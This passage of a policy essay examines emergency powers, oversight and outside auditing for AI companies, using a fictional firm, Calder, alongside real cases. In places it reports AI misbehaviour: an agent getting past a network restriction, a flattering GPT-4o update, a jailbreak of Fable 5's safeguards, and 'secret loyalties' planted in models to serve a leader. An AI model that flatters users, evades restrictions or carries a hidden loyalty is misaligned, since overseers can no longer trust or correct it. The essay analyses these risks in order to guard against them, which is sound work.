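At 5:40 the engineers are still repairing the database and the access is due to expire at 6:16, so three panel members agree to renew it. At 9:20 the repaired database passes normal approval, the chatbot starts answering questions about medicines again, and Haddad ends the access. By then the chatbot has left about 17,000 of these questions unanswered, most of which it would probably have answered correctly. The board gets notice that afternoon.

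The review, finished on Thursday, shows that Calder had never required a second approval for database updates. It also shows that at 4:10 Haddad raised the message limit of a customer who had complained. This may have been harmless, but the rule did not permit it. Calder reverses the increase, takes Haddad off the rota for six months and fixes the software, which should have blocked the command.

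### When exceptions become routine

Suppose Calder's staff open 600 privileged sessions a month, meaning logins that could change the live platform, and 3 of those sessions (0.5 per cent) use the emergency power. If 90 sessions (15 per cent) used it, the normal route would not be working. Perhaps approvers take too long, or people lack permissions they need for their work. Reprimanding the staff involved would not fix either problem.

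Calder should open an inquiry into the normal route when emergency powers are used 8 times in a month, rather than waiting for 90. If emergencies arrive independently at an average of 3 a month, a month with 8 or more will occur by chance only about once in seven years. The reviews would also become impractical at 90 uses a month. At six hours each, 3 reviews take 18 hours, while 90 take 540, the full-time work of more than three people.

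Hospitals have long faced this problem. Their systems usually grant access to patient records by role, but a doctor may need the record of a patient whom the system doesn't connect with her, so many hospitals let staff override the refusal. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs came from one system, and frequent overrides don't prove that staff were prying, but auditors could no longer treat an override as a sign that something unusual had happened.

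Auditing every override may not be feasible either. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student report from the Norwegian university NTNU, simulated two fictional scenarios and concluded that a large hospital could not check all its override logs, and that checking even a few per cent would take a great deal of work. The simulation is weaker evidence than the real logs, but the arithmetic is the same as Calder's.

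An expiry date does not prevent a power from becoming routine if the holder can renew it alone. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president issues a notice renewing it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties kept renewing it for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

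### Renewals that need a larger majority

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed to reverse this burden. Ackerman (2004) was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that each new attack would leave behind another set of repressive laws. His short version for The American Prospect would let the president declare an emergency alone for only a week or two, while Congress considered the matter. A majority of both houses could then extend it for two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about six months, 21 of the 100 senators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator" and said he was not committed to the exact figures.

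Calder can apply the same idea to its panel of five. Suppose that when the power is no longer needed, each member still votes to renew with a chance of 50 per cent, perhaps out of caution. When the power is needed, each votes to renew with a chance of 95 per cent. If the members decide independently, the power survives three renewals with these chances:

| Votes needed at each renewal | Power no longer needed | Power still needed |
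|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 12.5% | 99.7% |
| 3, 4, 4 | 1.8% | 95% |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.3% | 76% |

Requiring four votes from the second renewal onwards prevents most needless extensions, with only a modest risk of ending a necessary power. Requiring unanimity would end a necessary power about a quarter of the time, because one mistaken member could block its renewal. Calder should therefore adopt the four-vote rule in the middle row. The figures overstate how well every version of the rule would work, because the members will all hear the same briefing, probably from the holder who wants the renewal. The panel should also hear from someone who argues against renewal.

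Besides the voting rule, Ackerman's critics objected that his scheme let the government detain suspects for a limited time without the evidence that criminal law normally requires. Cole (2004) opened *The Priority of Morality* with the preventive detention campaign that the US attorney general had announced after the attacks, and thought Ackerman's scheme overlooked a moral problem. If detaining people without grounds is wrong, a deadline shortens the wrong but does not justify it. Calder's rule meets this objection by ruling out some acts, such as deleting logs, no matter how many people vote for them.

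In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) distrust all talk of setting the Constitution aside in times of peril, even to save it. They worry that a separate regime for emergencies makes it easier to leave the ordinary one. Ackerman thinks governments will leave it anyway, and that without a separate, temporary regime the damage becomes permanent. In *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004), he repeats his fear of a permanent and broad destruction of fundamental rights.

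The hospital evidence partly supports Tribe and Gudridge, since an easy override can displace the normal rule. But when Calder's emergency power lapses, its staff can still make the same change through normal approval, usually within hours. A legislature that lets emergency powers lapse may need months to pass an ordinary law, so a blocking minority can do much more harm in a country than in a company.

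### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum, has a public example of such a power in regular use. Holders of its tokens vote on software changes. Because those votes take weeks, Arbitrum's constitution lets a twelve-member Security Council act at once in an emergency if nine members agree. The council must then publish a report on what it did and why the emergency justified it. Token holders elect the members, with elections every six months, according to Particle.news' *Arbitrum Council Freezes $71 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

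In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency project, and some of the money reached an address on Arbitrum. The Council froze 30,766 ETH there, worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the Council replaced part of the network's software with a version that could move money without its holder's signature. The Council then moved the funds to an address that nobody controls and restored the original software. These steps were one indivisible operation, so the altered version never stayed in use. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

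Supporters could point to the narrow target, the report and the need for a later decision. The Council also said it had acted on information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. But NewsBTC considered the method more important than the sum because a governing body had overridden the rule that money on such a network stays where its holder puts it. The objection has force, because what the Council called a freeze worked by changing software and moving someone's property. The same method could presumably move anyone else's, and only the judgment of nine people limited it to a thief's. Under the distinction in Calder's rule, this was a change, so it was right to require far more than one person's agreement.

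The Council's report dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block published its story at 12:26 a.m. that day, so the freeze must have happened on the evening of the 20th. The mistake did no harm, but it is a reason to have software rather than people enter the times in such a record.

The Council used its power again in May, for a much less urgent repair. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* of 24 May (2026) describes a flaw in the contract that delays governance decisions before they take effect. Part of the system could give up its right to submit decisions to that contract, which might have blocked the normal route. No funds were at risk. The Council learned of the problem at 00:24 on 22 May, British time, and finished the repair at 18:50 on 24 May, more than 66 hours later.

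A sceptic could call this an early sign of routine use, since a problem that can wait nearly three days is hardly an emergency. The best defence is that a public vote would have disclosed the flaw to attackers weeks before anyone repaired it. Calder will face the same problem with security flaws. It could handle them through a separate confidential route with two approvers and keep the emergency power for cases that cannot wait.

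### Withdrawals and pauses by AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and restored the previous version. The company had finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release, but the company went ahead because other tests and feedback from trial users were positive. Staff changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

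OpenAI decided this itself, and in its published explanations it cited no written rule on when to withdraw an update. The withdrawal needed no end date, because the old version could stay in service until a better one was ready. The review was public and fairly frank, though OpenAI wrote it. More approvals would not have shortened the delay much, because most of it passed before the company recognised the problem. Editing the prompt was riskier than restoring the old version, because it added new instructions under pressure.

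The pauses of 2026 were a different kind of stop because they halted work inside the companies. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past a network restriction, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, and would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Unlike the two-week pause in August, the September pause depends on a condition that OpenAI itself judges.

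Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. Under the version of its written policy that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide on development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, and need advance approval from both only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose.

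Anthropic commits to delay in only a few situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress could end the delay before Anthropic can make that argument. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy sets no length, expiry or review date for a pause.

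A fixed expiry would work badly for these pauses. A person who switches off a chatbot may keep it off too long, but a company that halts its own training loses money every day and is more likely to restart too soon. Resuming should therefore be harder to approve than pausing. Calder could let either holder pause a training run, require a review every two weeks, and restart only after two people outside the training team confirm in writing that the fault has been repaired.

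### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two versions of one model, released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

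The Commerce Department made the decision in a letter from its secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. An ordinary licence application, by contrast, goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

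#### The written rule

The order fit poorly with the rules it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, yet applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Both are rules about exports, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet exports anything, since the user receives answers but never the weights or the code. The same export bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

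The government could reply that a foreign company can use distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The essay answers that the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that computers run does not count as an export, even though people can laboriously work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's position. He found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not reach that far.

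#### The facts and the end of the order

The two sides also disagreed about the trigger. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable, and said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that eight other models, including much weaker ones, produced the same demonstration. Others could test that claim if they had the Amazon report, but it comes from the company with most to gain from it. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence.

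The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after about 18 days, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. The order therefore led to a repair, though the fault may have been minor. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors, reported that Commerce kept the authority to reimpose the controls.

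Review came late and from outside the bureau. One company sued on 23 June, and members of Congress questioned Kessler in July. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that major policy increasingly comes in private letters to single companies rather than in rules that apply to everyone. Asked about future releases, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

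There is a case for some speed and secrecy. If the weakness had been as grave as Sacks described, publishing it would have helped attackers, and a month of consultation would have given them time. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a codified review instead of case-by-case action. But the government could have acted quickly and secretly while still giving the details to the company that had to repair the fault. The stop was also broader than the stated danger. As Rozenshtein warned, a bar on foreign staff could remove some of the researchers needed for the repair.

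A better trigger would depend on how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. A developer's own score should not decide whether the government can act. But if the government had to publish its score, or show it to a judge when secrecy was necessary, it could not use the power against a company merely because it disliked that company.

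### Whether a supplier can switch off a deployed model

In June Anthropic removed two models worldwide within hours, but in another dispute with the government it told a court that it had no way to switch off its models. Both can be true because the models ran in different places.

The other dispute began over limits on military use. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic wanted the government to agree not to use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the defence department held that it should decide which uses were safe. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In its first reply in court, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department warned that Anthropic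 "could attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations.

The claim about disabling a model in use has little support in the record. At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not alter Claude or cut off access to it once it was running on government systems. According to S&P Global, the government's lawyer did not dispute this and conceded that he had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the department's consent, though he said an audit was under way. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added in an April filing to a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no kill switch and could not see how the department used the model.

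Anthropic says the department can guard against changes made before delivery by testing each model before deploying it. Testing protects against an obvious refusal to work, but much less against behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, as Lamerton and Roger's work on hidden loyalties showed. The government's lawyer made a version of this argument when he pointed to future software updates. He offered no evidence that Anthropic had planned such a change, and Judge Rita Lin asked why someone who questions the way things work should be suspected of building a kill switch.

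Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the department had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". The ruling concerns what the government had shown, so it does not prove that no supplier could hide a switch in a model.

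Lin's ruling did not end the dispute either. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the department had made a separate designation under a different law. In April the appeals court refused to suspend that designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that in September the government still maintained that Lin's ruling did not affect the separate designation.

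A supplier's power to stop a model depends mainly on who runs the computers and who installs the updates. Calder runs its model on rented machines, so it can cut off any customer immediately, and its cloud provider can cut off Calder. A hospital that depends on the model should ask Calder to confirm both powers in writing, along with how much notice the hospital will get and how it can appeal. The hospital could also ask for a copy on its own machines that changes only when the hospital installs an update. Calder could not stop that copy, so the hospital would need to decide who holds the emergency power to stop it, what triggers that power and when it expires.

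## Hold executives and owners to the same controls

Nobody on Calder's emergency rota may touch a log, but the chief executive could rewrite that rule. She also hired the head of the policy team, signs the audit firm's contract and decides who gets promoted. The controls described so far bind engineers because someone above them enforces the rules. Executives and owners need an enforcer they cannot easily replace.

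Adding approvers does little if they all depend on the chief executive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a subordinate defers to her 80 per cent of the time, approving whatever she proposes. The rest of the time he judges her changes on their merits but mistakenly approves 10 per cent of the bad ones. Overall, he approves 82 per cent of her bad changes. Requiring approval from a second subordinate, who defers on the same occasions, only lowers this to 80.2 per cent. A single approver whom she cannot dismiss, and who defers 10 per cent of the time, would approve 19 per cent.

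### The argument from coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most detailed case for applying controls to leaders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in it that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They think established democracies are at risk too, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

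Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal only to the institution's leader. The report calls this risk factor singular loyalty, and it need not be hidden. The second is secret loyalty, which a chief executive could order a mostly AI staff to build into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on until it reached military systems. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people reserve the best systems for their own use in strategy, hacking or weapons design.

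A smaller version of singular loyalty could arise at Calder. If the coding agent took over the 34 engineers' work, a chief executive who wanted a hidden line in the prompt would no longer need to persuade an engineer to write it.

Forethought proposes rules, technical enforcement and a wider spread of power. Models should refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a loyalty in a model, and the company should log and review its internal use of AI. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Auditors should see the training data, the model's internals and ideally the code with its full edit history. A designated team should try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions to see whether anyone notices. Security has to hold against senior executives in particular, because they may have, or demand, the permissions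 needed to plant one.

To spread power, the company would tell employees, auditors, the executive branch and legislators from all major parties what its models can do and who is using them. It would also share the capabilities themselves, with tighter limits on the dangerous ones.

#### Objections

Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. A company might reasonably spend little on preventing a coup that needs robot soldiers. But an executive who wants a model to flatter her or recommend her other business needs no new technology. The coup scenario is therefore a better guide to how strong the controls may eventually have to be than to whether a company needs any now.

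A more practical worry is that a chief executive who needs a second signature will sometimes act too late. Forethought accepts that many of its measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. Calder's emergency rule avoids much of the delay by letting one person stop a service and requiring two only for a new change. A company that accepts the controls will still lose a few commercial opportunities that disappear overnight.

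Outside control can also shift the danger to whoever holds that control. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order that no other agency had reviewed led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters, so it proposes dividing oversight among several bodies that can each see what is going on, rather than handing control to the government as a whole. It also wants contracts that give both the company and the government a veto over particularly dangerous projects. This makes paralysis more likely, which is a real drawback, but it also means that capturing a single office would not give anyone full control.

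The hardest objection is that a leader who wants power could remove the safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors concede this, but reply that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms on which it bought a model, and that other powerful people would resist losing information they were used to receiving. They also think many leaders would take an easy opportunity but would not work to create one. They offer no data for this last claim, but if it is right, even removable controls would prevent most attempts. Only controls that somebody else holds would be of much use against a determined leader.

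### Who can overrule a chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer but contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision only afterwards, but the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. But according to Anthropic's original description of the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

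The chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report that explains its decisions and notes any redactions. Since July 2026 it has promised the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. This protects secrets, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version is misleading.

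Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no matching rule for a report about the chief executive.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A staff group gives advice, which the leadership may reject. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release. That committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive can approve those too. OpenAI promises a public announcement if it lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model, and this promise would cover one kind of override.

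A board's formal power may also fail when the board tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to reinstate him. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The staff may have been right about Altman, but a board can hardly dismiss a chief executive if most of the company would leave too.

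Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described their arrangements in less detail. Their 2025 frameworks leave decisions about dangerous models to internal councils at Google, senior leaders at Meta and designated staff at xAI. Management can amend all three frameworks, and none of them lets an outside body overrule management or commits the company to publishing an override. Ownership probably matters more than committees at these companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. These owners could vote out a director who refused them at the next shareholders' meeting.

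### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy once contained a rule meant to bind its own leaders. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

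On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest protections are now only recommendations. The company said that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

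This argument is stronger than a plain appeal to competition, since a pause protects nobody if it only changes who builds the dangerous model. But any developer can make the same argument at any time about any burdensome precaution. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This means it gave up the rule because of a forecast made by the people the rule restrained.

Defenders of the change can point out that the pledge was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always amend its policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might lower its requirements if competitors ignored similar ones. The old pledge was still valuable because it promised a pause when the company might prefer to continue. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which nobody had doubted.

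The episode was a mixed result for self-imposed rules. Outsiders could read the old text, the new text and the reasons for the change, which is more than most companies offer. But no one outside Anthropic could refuse the amendment. The current policy also lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Calder could do better by applying stricter rules at once and delaying looser ones for 90 days after publication. Employees, customers and regulators would have time to object while the old rule still applied. Calder could also write the most important rules into its customers' contracts, which it cannot amend alone.

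### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They would also be a poor way to catch misconduct by an executive, who can change a model after the testers leave.

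Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had begun work there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

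These terms are good for detecting misuse by leaders because "practices" could include how executives use their access. Excluding legally privileged material weakens them, since an executive can try to hide misuse by involving a lawyer.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of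 models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four projects is looking for misuse by staff. Apollo might come across it by chance, because it will see training data and records of interventions in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule would cover an unselected engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that an executive had ordered a secret change.

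Even an approved conversation might not reach the public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomed the projects and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the projects did not amount to the employee-level access Altman had promised.

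Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint to the radio station and noted that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Staff may hesitate to talk anyway. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the same message to an evaluator could be both a safety warning and a breach of the rules. An agreement with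 evaluators should therefore list what employees may tell them without permission.

### Governments and the White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other things, the companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC noted that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm to examine something harmless. The accord leaves room for very different arrangements. OpenAI cites it in support of its four assessments, and METR's work at Anthropic also fulfils it on quite different terms.

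Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without a company's invitation. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access that may include source code. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover changes by insiders only where the change bears on one of the Act's duties, such as the duty to secure the most powerful models. They probably would not cover a secret instruction that makes a model recommend the chief executive's other business.

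| Outside check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker can see | Can the company block publication? | Does it cover changes by insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly what its own risk assessors see | No, but it can require narrow redactions | It could, through findings on practices and incidents |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models and data; approved staff | It can withhold confidential evidence | Only by chance |
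| White House accord | The company | Whatever the two sides agree | Depends on the agreement | Only if the agreement includes it |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Documents, the model and possibly source code | No, though the Office must protect trade secrets | Where the change bears on a duty in the Act |

Courts can go further than any evaluator by ordering executives to hand over documents and testify under oath. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. The allegations concern what the models did. A lawsuit also comes after the harm and works much better if the company has kept its records.

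### How outsiders can have deep access safely

Evaluators can also be privileged operators. An evaluator who can read a company's code and training data could leak them, and one who can retrain a model could tamper with it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside access, including model theft, model manipulation, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. Its remedies are mostly familiar, such as least privilege and time limits, and it specifies whether the developer, the evaluator or both should apply each one. The list comes from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so its severity ratings are informed opinion. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

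*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Evaluators' knowledge of the model and the time they have with it also matter. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

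To limit the dangers of giving evaluators deeper access, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens, on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents, and software for testing a model's internals without obtaining a copy. They think such measures can probably contain the risk because other industries already rely on many of them. Their argument is by analogy, and few outsiders have yet had deep enough access to an advanced model to test it.

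Evaluators who work for several developers can also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly for this reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the METR team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction limits leaks, but it also means few people can check the team's judgement.

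For Calder, the sensible arrangement is to let the auditor read almost everything but change nothing on the live platform. She can run her experiments on a copy, and the log should record her actions like anyone else's.

### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

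An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to please it. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

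The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Rechecking a chimney is also much easier than rechecking a search for hidden loyalties. But the experiment suggests how a company hires its auditor can matter as much as the auditor's skill.

AI companies choose their own evaluators, which is the opposite of what worked in Gujarat. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture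 does not meet. Anthropic says that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and it was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

A non-profit that takes no fee still needs the company's permission to enter, and may soften a finding to keep that permission. In the report carried by NDTV, Reuters wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence real decisions.

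Calder cannot set up a central fund alone, but it can copy some of the fund's effects. Its board committee could appoint the audit firm for a single five-year term, pay the whole fee into a separate account at the start, and bar the firm from selling Calder anything else. The firm's income from Calder would then not depend on what it reported. A second firm could recheck a sample of the audit firm's work.

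### A test for judging a company

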